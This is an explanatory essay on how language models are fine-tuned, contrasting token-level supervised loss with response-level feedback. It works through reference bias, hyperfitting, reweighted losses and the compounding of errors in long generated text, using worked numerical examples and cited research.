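# Token-level and response-level supervision for long text, and the bias of reference answers

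## Reference answers, token-level loss and feedback on whole responses

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. At this stage, the model can continue a document well but is bad at answering questions. Asked about the capital of France, it might add a question about Germany and then one about Italy, as Lambert (2026) describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers then turn the model into an assistant through further training, called post-training.

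A model can learn by copying answers that a person or another model has written, or by writing its own answers and receiving feedback on them. Many recipes do both, copying first. The literature tends to call the first method "token-level" training and the second "sequence-level" training. These labels cause a good deal of confusion because they combine several largely unrelated differences.

### Copying a reference answer

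A token is a word or part of a word, and it is the unit that the model predicts. Given a prompt $x$ and whatever text already follows it, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces a token that marks the end. Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, since it amounts to a rule for choosing the next token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ is the product of the probabilities along the way:

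$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$.

A *reference answer* is an answer supplied with a prompt, either for a model to copy or for comparison with the model's own answer. *Imitation data* is a set of prompts with reference answers for a model to reproduce. Lambert recalls that soon after ChatGPT appeared, sets of some 10,000 human-written examples were the state of the art. Large synthetic sets, with answers from other models, now work best for most tasks and can contain about a million prompts.

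*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to give high probability to each token of the reference answers. The software feeds in the prompt and the complete reference answer, looks up at each position how much probability the model gave to the reference's next token, and takes the logarithm. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, write the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as follows for one answer:

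$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The sum normally excludes prompt tokens, so the model is not trained to predict users' questions. At each position, the target assigns probability 1 to the reference's token and 0 to every other token in the vocabulary. A training signal like this one, which scores each token separately, is called *token-level supervision*.

When the model predicts token 50 during training, it sees the reference's first 49 tokens, even if it would have written something quite different by then. This is called *teacher forcing*. In use, the model has only its own text to continue, and this mismatch is called *exposure bias*. *S²LMR* (2026), a paper on document retrieval, describes the same worry that a model trained only on correct beginnings stays unfamiliar with the noisier ones it will produce itself.

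### Feedback on what the model writes

*Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares the data used in the two kinds of training. SFT uses queries with expert answers, while preference data contain several model answers to each query and a record of which ones people preferred. A *preference pair* is two responses to one prompt, with a label for the better one. Where human labels are too slow or too expensive, the labels can come from an *LLM judge*, which is a language model prompted to score or compare responses.

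A *reward model* is a model that learns from preference pairs to give any response a score. The usual version rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that response A beats response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that scores 2 higher than the other has about an 88 per cent chance of being preferred. The data has no labels for which parts of the text made the better response better.

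In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring responses more probable and the low-scoring ones less probable. A penalty keeps the policy close to its *starting model*, a fixed copy from before this stage. Papers call this copy the reference model, but it is unrelated to reference answers. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) needs no separate reward model because the policy itself can represent the reward and so can be trained directly on the preference pairs, as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) explains. Both methods use *response-level feedback*, which is one score or comparison for a whole response. *Sentence-level feedback* gives a separate score to each sentence, passage or factual claim.

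Distillation trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). In its older form, the student copies text that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies a signal at each token. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) defines the method this way. A response of 1,000 tokens then gets up to 1,000 separate signals. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) contrasts this with reinforcement learning on outcomes, which mainly provides one score for the whole response.

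### One sum, two names

Now take the logarithm of the product above. It becomes a sum:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The left side is the log-probability of the whole answer, and the right side is the SFT loss with its sign reversed. For example, if the tokens in a three-token answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the whole answer has probability 0.1. The natural logarithms of the token probabilities are −0.69, −0.22 and −1.39, which add up to −2.30, the logarithm of 0.1.

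So SFT, the standard example of token-level training, also maximizes the probability of a sequence. Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, write the SFT loss as the negative log-probability of the entire answer, which is the same loss that Xie and colleagues write token by token.

Methods described as response-level also act on individual tokens, because a reinforcement-learning update can only change token probabilities. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes standard RLHF as token-level optimization with a reward that arrives only after the full response. On-policy distillation often starts from a "sequence-level" measure of distance between student and teacher, which splits exactly into token-level terms, as *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. According to *TokenRatio* (2026), existing preference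 methods called "token-level" still fit a model of preferences between whole responses and differ mainly in how they distribute that signal over token positions.

Lambert calls SFT a per-token update and says that RLHF tunes completions at the level of the response. As an intuition this is fair. But the difference does not lie in whether the formula has a sum over tokens in it, because they all do. A general form that Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, use for a whole family of methods shows where it does lie. For one answer of length $|y|$, the direction of the update is

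$$\frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} c_t \, \nabla \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The gradient $\nabla \log p$ is the change to the parameters that most quickly makes token $t$ more probable, and $c_t$ is the weight on that change. SFT sets $c_t = 1$ for every token of every reference answer. Reinforcement learning derives $c_t$ from the score, so the weight can be large, small or negative.

### Four choices

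What a method rewards depends on who wrote the text, what standard it is scored against, how large a unit gets its own score, and how the update averages over tokens. A developer can make these four choices more or less independently.

Training is *on-policy* if the model itself has just written the text, and *off-policy* if the text comes from another source. Lambert notes that in reinforcement learning proper, on-policy text comes from the exact current version of the model, whereas people who work on preference tuning also apply the word to text from a checkpoint before that stage. Text can also be partly the model's own. Karan and colleagues have the model rewrite expert answers step by step, keeping the content, until the wording is closer to what the model would have produced. They then run ordinary SFT on the result.

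A response can be judged against a reference answer or on its quality. Under a reference standard, a text counts as good because it is in the data set. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), SFT learns only from positive samples, while reinforcement learning uses good, bad and indifferent ones and weights each by its reward. A teacher model's token probabilities fall between the two standards. They are not a fixed answer to copy, but they measure agreement with another model rather than whether a reader would be pleased. References can also cause *reference bias*, where training or judgment favours features of the reference answer that do not make an answer better.

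The unit of supervision can be a token, a sentence, a paragraph or the complete response. It depends on where separate scores enter, not on where the weights $c_t$ end up. Some RLHF implementations copy one score onto every token of a response. Others train a second network to estimate how much each token contributed, which gives every token a different weight, although the reward model still produced only one score for the whole response.

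Averaging the loss over an answer's tokens changes how much each token counts. The identity between the two log-probabilities holds for the plain sum, which Xie and colleagues use; Wang and colleagues divide the sum by the length of the answer. Under the sum, a 1,000-token answer contributes a hundred times as many terms as a 10-token one. After the division, the two answers count equally, so a token in the long one counts a hundredth as much as a token in the short one. Lambert gives a reinforcement-learning example with two equally scored responses, one of 4 tokens and one of 7. Averaging within each response first gives each token in the short one a gradient of 0.25 and each token in the long one 0.14. Dividing both sums by the same constant gives every token 0.14.

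| Method | Who wrote the text | Scored against | Unit with its own score | Averaging over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | A reference author (person or other model) | The reference answer | Token | Sum, or sum divided by answer length |
| DPO | Usually a model, before training began | A preference label | Pair of whole responses | Sum within each response |
| RLHF | The policy | A reward model's judgment | Whole response | Varies: per response, per batch or by a constant |
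| On-policy distillation | The policy | A teacher's token probabilities | Token | Usually the mean over the response |

The table lists the common forms, but many methods mix them. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, for example, the model writes several answers, a checker removes the wrong ones, and SFT runs on the rest. This method uses the SFT loss on text the model wrote, and the checker judges whole responses. In the formula of Wang and colleagues, the weight $c_t$ is 1 for every token of a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Other papers classify the methods differently. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) separates data source, reward function and algorithm, while *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) considers only whether the text comes from the model and how dense the signal is.

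Comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning usually change all of these choices together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) make this criticism in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* and then vary only which model wrote the training text. They distilled 8-billion-parameter teachers into a 1-billion-parameter student on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning, using text written by either the student or the teacher. The best average accuracy was 72 per cent with the student's text and 73 per cent with the teacher's, though the student's own text did help it on harder variants of the arithmetic task. These tasks have correct answers, so the result does not carry over directly to essays or reports, but it is a reason not to attribute every advantage of reinforcement learning to training on the model's own text.

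### Why length matters

The choices hardly matter for a question about the capital of France, because there are few acceptable answers and a model that gives high probability to one of them is nearly sure to answer well.

Two good 1,000-word essays on why the Roman Republic fell may share almost no sentences if one goes through the events in order and the other goes cause by cause. Xie and colleagues observe that even a single token in realistic SFT data is rarely the only valid continuation, and over a long answer the alternatives multiply. A model that gave every token of a 1,000-token reference a probability of 0.9 would still produce that exact text only about once in $10^{46}$ attempts. A model that nearly always writes a good essay can therefore give a particular reference answer a tiny probability, and raising that probability is at best an indirect way to train the model to write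 good essays.

Much of what readers value in a long text also depends on the whole text rather than on any single token. An essay can contradict its first page on its last, repeat itself, or leave out the main point, even if every word plausibly follows the one before. In *Breaking the Long Horizon*, Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) train models to write reports and score each paragraph on its fit with the section title and outline, its coherence with the preceding text, and its relevance to the question. All three criteria relate the paragraph to something outside it. They note that intermediate steps in mathematical reasoning can often be checked against fairly explicit criteria, while a paragraph of a report usually has many valid versions.

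Judging the whole response avoids that difficulty but creates another, because a single score has to guide changes to thousands of tokens, some of which deserved a better score and some a worse one. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) considers one judgment per answer sufficient for short tasks but inadequate for long text, where errors and merits are unevenly distributed. Working out which parts of a response raised or lowered its score is called *credit assignment*, and it gets harder as the response gets longer.

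## What the token-level loss rewards in a long answer

Supervised fine-tuning has no credit-assignment problem, because every token of the reference answer has its own loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for that token. The loss depends only on $p$, and not on what the token means, which other tokens the model gave higher probability, or how much a reader would mind seeing one of them instead.

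### A synonym and a wrong date

Suppose a reference answer describes "a big hall" and later says that the hall opened in 1932. For simplicity, treat the year as one token. The model assigns a probability of 0.1 to "big" and 0.8 to "large" where the reference has "big", and 0.1 to "1932" and 0.8 to "1923" where the reference has "1932". The loss is $-\ln 0.1 = 2.30$ at both positions, even though no reader would object to "large" and 1923 is false.

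The resulting updates are the same size too. A model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. Xie and colleagues write the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit $z_k$ of token $k$ as

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - Q_k$$

where $Q_k$ is the target probability, 1 for the reference's token and 0 for all others. Training moves each logit against its gradient. It therefore raises "big" in proportion to 0.9 and lowers "large" in proportion to 0.8, and it does exactly the same to 1932 and 1923. The harmless synonym gets the same push downwards as the false date.

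In a long answer, a single fact also contributes only a small part of the total loss. If a 500-token answer has a total loss of 250, or 0.5 per token, raising the probability of the correct date from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the total by 2.20, which is under 1 per cent. The model could get the same reduction with the date still wrong by making each of the other 499 tokens about 0.4 per cent more probable, such as 0.6026 instead of 0.6. In a 40-token summary with the same average loss, the same change to the date would lower the total by 11 per cent.

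*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) says that maximum likelihood does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice among synonyms. It gives this as one cause of the gap between the likelihood of human-written text and the quality that people see in a model's output. The paper's task was to write summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, so the loss from important errors is diluted more in long answers.

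The loss still trains the model toward the correct date. A probability of 0.1 produces one of the stronger updates in the answer, and a model that could fit every token would get the date right too. The equal penalty matters when the model cannot fit everything, especially on new prompts. On such prompts, a lower loss can come from better facts or from a closer match to the reference answers' phrasing, and the total does not show which.

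### Would enough data average out the wording?

One reply is that synonyms stop mattering once there is enough data. Some authors write "big" and others write "large", so the pushes in opposite directions should balance. To test this, let $q$ be the distribution of tokens that reference authors would write at a given point. The expected loss there splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[-\log p(y)] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

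The entropy $H(q)$ measures how much the authors vary, and no amount of training changes it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_k q(k) \log \frac{q(k)}{p(k)}$$

which is zero only when the model's distribution matches the authors'. If half of them write "big" and half "large", the best possible model puts 0.5 on each, and a loss of 0.69 remains at that position. It remains for every model, so it does no harm. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit it, the reply is correct about synonyms. It is correct about the date as well, provided the authors agree on it.

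Long answers are far from that limit. Good ones differ so much in wording that the data contains exactly one continuation at most positions deep in an answer, so the model can average over alternatives only by generalizing across similar contexts. This probably works well for "big" and "large", which appear in thousands of places. It should work less well for a choice that comes up once per essay, such as which cause of a war to discuss first. Repeated passes over a small data set make it harder, because each pass pushes the model's prediction at every position back towards the one recorded token.

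### Poor references count too

Even perfect averaging only reproduces the writers as a population, including their worst work. This is another of the causes that Stiennon and colleagues listed, since likelihood rewards the model for putting probability on all the human demonstrations, even the low-quality ones.

The incentive comes from the direction of the KL divergence, which is called the *forward* KL. The sum weights each token by $q$, the authors' probability. If authors sometimes write a token and the model gives it almost no probability, the logarithm becomes very large. The reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, weights each token by the model's probability and so penalizes the model for writing what the authors would not.

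Suppose 90 per cent of references give the date as 1932 and 10 per cent wrongly give 1923. The expected loss is lowest, at 0.33, when the model also gives the wrong date 10 per cent of the time. If the model gave the wrong date only 1 per cent of the time, its expected loss would rise to 0.47.

The forward KL also penalises nonsense only lightly. If a model always puts 1 per cent of its probability on tokens that make no sense in context, this adds $500 \times (-\ln 0.99) = 5.0$ to the loss over a 500-token reference, or 2 per cent of a total of 250. If we sample 500 tokens from the same model, about five of them will be nonsense.

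Developers can undo part of this when the model generates text. If the software always picks the most probable token, it never picks 1923 in the example above. Stiennon and colleagues note that methods other than plain sampling, such as beam search (which compares several candidate continuations to find a highly probable one), often improve quality substantially but can lead to repetition. Their list also includes exposure bias.

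The pull towards poor references matters less when the references are carefully edited, because they include little bad work to cover. Coverage can also be an advantage, since a model for fiction should not write only the most common plot. The objection about synonyms and dates is harder to answer, because it holds even when every reference is excellent.

### Loss against judged quality

Two well-known projects found that a model with a lower loss on held-out references (ones kept out of training) doesn't always write answers that readers prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the InstructGPT models, reports that the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) models overfitted on held-out loss after one epoch (one pass through the data), but that training for more epochs improved both the reward model's scores and human preference ratings.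 OpenAI chose its final SFT model by reward-model score.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model for 15 epochs on 1,000 carefully selected prompts and answers. They tracked its *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 13 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 13 tokens. Perplexity did not correlate with the quality of the model's answers, so they picked checkpoints from between the fifth and tenth epochs by hand, using 50 held-out prompts.

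Both findings came up while choosing a checkpoint, and neither project set out to test the loss. Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, pushed overfitting much further. They trained models on 2,000 passages of 256 tokens each, for 20 epochs, until the training loss was close to zero, which they call *hyperfitting*. The models then continued 300 passages from Wikipedia, news and fiction, given the first 32 tokens of each, and annotators compared each continuation with the original text. The preference columns below give the percentage of comparisons in which annotators preferred the model's version or found it equally good, for texts of 256 tokens including the opening.

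| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Original model, most probable token | Original model, sampling | Hyperfitted, most probable token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) | 245 | 467 | 4.9 | 21.1 | 34.3 |
| DeepSeek (7 billion) | 34 | 545 | 17.1 | 35.6 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 36 | 389 | 25.6 | 38.5 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 29 | 255 | 34.4 | not tested | 52.4 |

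Perplexity on the opening passages rose up to sixteenfold while the ratings improved. Carlsson and colleagues attribute this to hyperfitted models putting nearly all their probability on one token. On the original texts, hyperfitting raised the average probability of the 8-billion-parameter model's top token from 48 to 74 per cent. In the earlier example, a model might give "large" nearly all the probability and "big" only 0.0001. Its sentence with "large" is perfectly good, but its loss is 9.2 where the reference uses "big", and a few such losses greatly raise the average.

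Hyperfitting looks most impressive when compared with an ordinary model that always picks its most probable token, an easy baseline to beat because such models tend to fall into loops and repeat the same sentence. Against ordinary sampling, the gain at 256 tokens was between 4 and 13 percentage points. In a shorter test with 128 tokens, the hyperfitted DeepSeek and 8-billion-parameter Llama models did no better than the original models with sampling. But the argument that loss and quality diverge doesn't require a large gain, only that perplexity got much worse while the text did not.

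Memorization does not explain the ratings. Fewer than 2 per cent of the generated texts shared a run of more than ten tokens with the training passages. When Carlsson and colleagues blocked the models from reciting training text, the 8-billion-parameter model's rating fell only from 42.9 to 41.2. The content of the training passages did matter, in a way they could not explain. The same model averaged 66 per cent when trained on news but 41 per cent when trained on fiction, and the news-trained version was better even at continuing fiction.

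*Beyond Temperature* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that hyperfitting changes which tokens a model ranks first, as well as making it more confident. The paper compared a hyperfitted TinyLlama with the original model after sharpening the original's probabilities to the same average entropy. The sharpened model still repeated 60 per cent of its two-token sequences, against 14 per cent for the hyperfitted one. This was predictable, because uniform sharpening never changes which token ranks first. In a sample of 256 steps, 39 per cent of the hyperfitted model's tokens had not ranked first in the original, and 13 per cent had ranked below tenth. Giving the original model a fixed bonus for the words that hyperfitting promoted most did not reproduce the effect, so the reordering depends on context. These comparisons measured repetition and variety of vocabulary, which are only part of what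 readers care about.

Hyperfitting uses the ordinary SFT loss throughout, so it is evidence against using held-out loss to measure quality, not against training with that loss. Training a model to copy references token by token can improve its writing in ways that don't show up in the probability it assigns to other references.

### From short passages to books

The texts in these experiments are about a paragraph or two long. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026), Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues at Pageshift Entertainment applied the method to whole novels. They turned about 6,000 public-domain books into training examples, each with a prompt, a detailed plan and the full text. The average example has 107,000 tokens. Following the hyperfitting recipe, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model with the standard loss until it produced confident, low-entropy continuations.

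They then compared first chapters on seven criteria from narrative theory, such as whether a character responds to a blocked goal. Their model passed more often than GPT-5.5 on all seven and more often than Claude Opus 4.8 on four. Their model left a mystery open at the end of the first chapter 32 per cent of the time, compared with under 8 per cent for each assistant. The company ran this evaluation itself and used language models to extract the information for the scores. The comparison also can't separate the effect of hyperfitting from other factors, since the training books, the plans and the underlying model all differ from those of the two assistants.

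Agreement with the chapter's plan fell from 73 per cent in the first chapter to 51 per cent in the last one evaluated, which Zierstek and colleagues consider insufficient for reliable book-length writing. The token-level loss may partly explain the decline, although they did not test this. If a character dies in chapter 3 and speaks in chapter 20, only a handful of the 107,000 tokens carry the contradiction, and the loss gives them no more weight than any others.

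### Giving unlikely tokens less weight

A popular repair keeps the references and changes the loss at each token from $-\log p$ to $-p$. The gradient of $p$ is $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$, so the new update is

$$\nabla(-p) = -p \, \nabla \log p$$

In Wang and colleagues' general formula, the weight $c_t$ is then $p$ instead of 1. A reference token with probability 0.9 keeps nine-tenths of its usual update, and one with probability 0.001 keeps a thousandth. The reasoning is that a token to which the model assigns very low probability may be noise, or one arbitrary choice among many, and forcing the model to fit it can damage what the model learned in pretraining.

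This also weakens the pull towards poor references. If 90 per cent of authors write 1932 and 10 per cent write 1923, the log loss is lowest when the model copies those proportions, but the expected value of $-p$ is lowest when the model always writes 1932, the most common choice. This makes the model's answers less varied, and the model would also learn a mistake if most of the authors made it.

The repair reduces the upward push on both the synonym "big" and the date 1932 from 0.9 to 0.09. This is welcome for the synonym, because "large" was fine, but it also means the model mostly keeps its false date.

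Xie and colleagues explain such losses as choices of a target distribution. They ask what probabilities a given loss is driving the model towards at each position, and write the answer as

$$Q = \gamma \, \delta_y + (1 - \gamma) \, \tilde{\pi}$$

Here $\delta_y$ puts all probability on the reference's token, $\gamma$ is the degree of trust in that token, and $\tilde{\pi}$ spreads the remainder over alternatives. Standard SFT has $\gamma = 1$. The $-p$ loss has $\gamma = p$, and its $\tilde{\pi}$ is the model's current distribution. In the example, the targets for "big" and "large" are 0.19 and 0.72, compared with the model's current probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8. The targets for 1932 and 1923 are also 0.19 and 0.72. Xie and colleagues point out that a low probability can mean that the reference token is doubtful or that the model lacks the knowledge that SFT should teach. The $-p$ loss weakens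 the training signal in both cases.

Their own method, Target-SFT, uses a teacher model to fill in $\tilde{\pi}$. Suppose, at the strongest setting, that the teacher splits its probability evenly between "big" and "large" but puts 0.95 on 1932. The target becomes 0.55 for "big" and 0.96 for 1932, so the method now treats the two positions differently, because the teacher gives the correct date a high probability. If the teacher instead put 0.95 on 1923, the target for 1932 would be about 0.15.

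The gains on reasoning tasks are often large. Xie and colleagues trained seven models in ten combinations of model and data set, six on mathematics and four on medicine. The $-p$ loss beat standard SFT in eight of them. In one of those eight, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model that started at 15 per cent accuracy reached 17 with standard SFT and 33 with $-p$. In the remaining two combinations, $-p$ scored 32 per cent against 41 for standard SFT, and 39 against 47. Target-SFT had the best average in all ten, though its lead was less than half a point in two.

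In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models on worked solutions of increasing complexity. The $-p$ loss did better than $-\log p$ on the simple solutions, but fell well behind as the solutions became longer and more complex. They used the same training settings for both losses, so separate tuning might narrow the gap. Still, the result fits the formula. Elaborate solutions presumably contain more steps that the model would not have taken by itself, and $-p$ weakens the training signal on those steps.

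These tests all use tasks with checkable answers, such as problems in mathematics, medicine, science or programming. We can only guess how far the results carry over to long prose, but Yu and colleagues' result is a reason for caution. A developer who wants a model to sound less like an assistant and more like a novelist needs it to learn words and phrasings to which it currently assigns low probability, and the $-p$ loss would weaken the updates for those words most.

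In the worked example, the model gives both "big" and "1932" a probability of 0.1. Any loss that depends only on the probability of the reference's token therefore has the same value for both, however it is tuned. Some methods instead weight tokens by the entropy of the model's whole distribution, but that does not help if the entropy is the same at both positions.

One variant in Xie and colleagues' catalogue separates such cases without a teacher's probabilities. It updates only the tokens for which every alternative tried makes the final answer wrong. This would exclude "Big" and keep "1932", but it requires something outside the loss to judge the completed answer. A short program can do this for a mathematics problem by comparing final results, but an essay has no final result to compare, so a person or a model has to judge it.

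## How errors build up when a model continues its own text

When a model trained by teacher forcing generates text, it continues from what it has already written, including any mistakes. Suppose it writes that a hall opened in 1923 instead of 1932. The wrong year stays in the text and influences every later token, so the model may later say that the hall was nine years old in 1932. The error could not carry forward this way during training, because the model predicts each token from the preceding reference text, which says 1932.

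Exposure bias can cause errors beyond those a model would make even when continuing reference text. A mistake in the model's own text may produce a beginning unlike those in the training data, which makes the next prediction worse than usual and takes the text further from the data. If the model's error rate is the same after its own text as after reference text, exposure bias does no harm, even if that rate is high.

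### The argument from 0.999

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, cite the AI researcher Yann LeCun among those who have speculated that this build-up of errors is a fundamental limitation. The popular version of the argument takes one line of arithmetic. If each token is wrong with probability 0.001, a 2,000-token answer contains no wrong token with probability

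$$0.999^{2000} \approx 0.14$$

For 10,000 tokens the probability is about 0.00005.

This multiplication assumes that errors are independent and equally likely everywhere, so it leaves out exposure bias, which would make errors more likely after earlier errors. Under these assumptions, a 2,000-token answer has two wrong tokens on average and a 4,000-token answer has four, so the second half of the longer answer is as good as the first.

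The result sounds much worse than that because a single wrong token makes the whole answer count as a failure. This is reasonable for a proof, where one false step can invalidate everything that follows, but an essay with a wrong date in its second paragraph may be fine otherwise. The argument also assumes that every token is either right or wrong, but writing "large" instead of "big" isn't an error.

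Recovery changes the arithmetic a lot. Suppose that a text on track goes off track with probability 0.001 at each token, and that a text off track returns with probability 0.05, so that a typical lapse lasts 20 tokens. In the long run, the share of tokens off track is

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.05} \approx 0.02$$

With recovery, the probability that the text is off track is about 2 per cent at both token 2,000 and token 20,000. Without any recovery, it would be 86 per cent at token 2,000. The error rate per token is the same in both cases, so that rate alone doesn't determine whether long answers must fail.

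### The square of the length

The classic theoretical result comes from imitation learning, where a system learns to act from an expert's demonstrations. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, trains the system to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. SFT is a special case in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. Behaviour cloning is risky for a self-driving car, for example, because if the expert never leaves the road, the recordings contain no examples of how to get back onto it.

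Suppose a model goes off track with probability $\varepsilon$ at each token and never recovers. An error at position $t$ of a $T$-token answer then spoils the $T - t$ tokens after it as well. For small $\varepsilon$, the expected number of spoiled tokens is roughly

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t) \approx \frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a 100-token answer has about 5 spoiled tokens, and a 200-token answer has about 19, nearly four times as many.

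Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that behaviour cloning can do this badly. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, restate the bound. When each step can earn a reward of up to 1,

$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{model}) \lesssim T^2 L$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward, $L$ is the average rate at which the model departs from the expert in situations the expert visited, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. Ross and Bagnell also found a task with only three states in which the loss really does grow with the square of the length. For most tasks, though, the bound is only a ceiling.

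DAgger is one algorithm that addresses this problem. The learner acts, the expert records what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on those corrections. The loss then grows in proportion to $\mu T$, where $\mu$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert can always recover with little added loss, the total loss grows linearly in $T$.

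### When training on long answers prevents the build-up

Foster and colleagues show that the square is avoidable without an expert on call, if training uses the log loss. In the form in which Rohatgi and colleagues state the result, the model that minimizes the SFT loss satisfies

$$D^2(\text{model}, \text{authors}) \le \frac{2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of reference answers, $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could choose between, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. $D$ is the Hellinger distance between the two distributions over complete answers:

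$$D^2(P, Q) = \sum_y \left(\sqrt{P(y)} - \sqrt{Q(y)}\right)^2$$

If a reader scores each complete answer from 0 to 1, the model's expected score is at most $D$ below that of the reference answers. The bound on $D$ does not depend on the answer length $T$. For example, with 10,000 reference answers, a million candidate models and $\delta = 0.01$, $D$ is at most 0.061, whether the answers have 100 tokens or 10,000.

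This works because the SFT loss is also the negative log-probability of the whole answer. If a model is slightly wrong at each of 2,000 positions, each error adds to the loss for that reference answer, so longer references push the error per token further down. The 0.999 argument treats the error rate as fixed, but under these conditions it falls as the length grows.

The guarantee holds only if one of the candidate models matches the authors exactly and the same parameters serve every position, as they do in current language models. If each position had its own parameters, $\log |\Pi|$ would grow with the length. The guarantee also applies only when the whole answer gets a single score. If each token instead earns up to one point and quality is the total, and authors vary in what they write, the data needed can again grow with the square of the length.

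Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, training on demonstrations of different lengths. When they scaled the total reward to be independent of length, the imitator did no worse on longer tasks. In simplified experiments with language generation, performance was also largely independent of length, though they call those results more nuanced.

### When no available model matches the authors

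Rohatgi and colleagues drop the assumption that some candidate matches the authors exactly. They think it can fail when a model of limited capacity has to represent all the text on the internet, or when a small model copies a much stronger one. They construct cases in which the best available model is close to the authors,

$$\min_{\pi \in \Pi} D^2(\pi, \text{authors}) \le \varepsilon^2$$

while the model that minimizes the log loss has

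$$D^2(\text{model}, \text{authors}) \ge c \cdot \min(1, \varepsilon^2 T)$$

for some constant $c$. A good model exists at every length, but training selects another one that gets worse as answers get longer.

A made-up example with two models shows how this can happen. Model A matches the authors perfectly except on one unusual answer in 10,000, where its loss exceeds the authors' own by 2 per token, so its average excess loss is 0.0002 per token. Model B is slightly off everywhere, with an excess of 0.0001 per token, so it has the lower log loss. But however long the answers are, A still goes wrong on only one in 10,000. B's small errors add up to a divergence of 0.2 over 2,000 tokens and 1 over 10,000, by which point its answers are easy to tell apart from the authors'.

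The forward KL pushes a model to cover everything, which does more harm as the text gets longer. Changing the loss helps only to a degree. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any training objective that adds up separate scores for tokens can multiply the best achievable error by a factor proportional to the text length $T$. The proof also covers methods like DAgger that train on the learner's own text. One estimator avoids this factor but requires an impractical optimization. They also show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can do much better in general for a simplified family of language models.

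Real language models surely don't match the writers they imitate exactly, so Rohatgi and colleagues' setting is more realistic. But their lower bounds describe worst cases and don't show how large the effect is when an ordinary model writes an ordinary essay.

### Measuring the build-up

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, measured this buildup of errors in a small, 117-million-parameter GPT-2 model. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and let it continue up to a length of 512 tokens. A second GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, served as an approximation of the true distribution of text. At each position, they measured how far the first model's predictions diverged from the second's, once on the real passages and once on the first model's own continuations. The difference between the two measurements is the excess error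 due to exposure bias.

The excess was 70 per cent with beam search, 61 per cent when the model always picked its most probable token, 39 per cent with ordinary sampling, and 25 per cent with extra randomness (a sampling temperature of 1.2). The less random methods also produced far more repetition.

Arora and colleagues describe the growth of total error as near-quadratic. Yet an excess of 70 per cent means 1.7 times the error of a model with no build-up, while their worst-case bound for 512 tokens allows 512 times. The measured result was therefore much closer to no build-up than to the worst case. They also acknowledge a 2019 finding by He and colleagues that language models can recover from their own errors. Another weakness is that they use a GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia as a stand-in for the truth, and there is no special reason to trust that model on how to continue a paragraph that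 repeats the same sentence five times.

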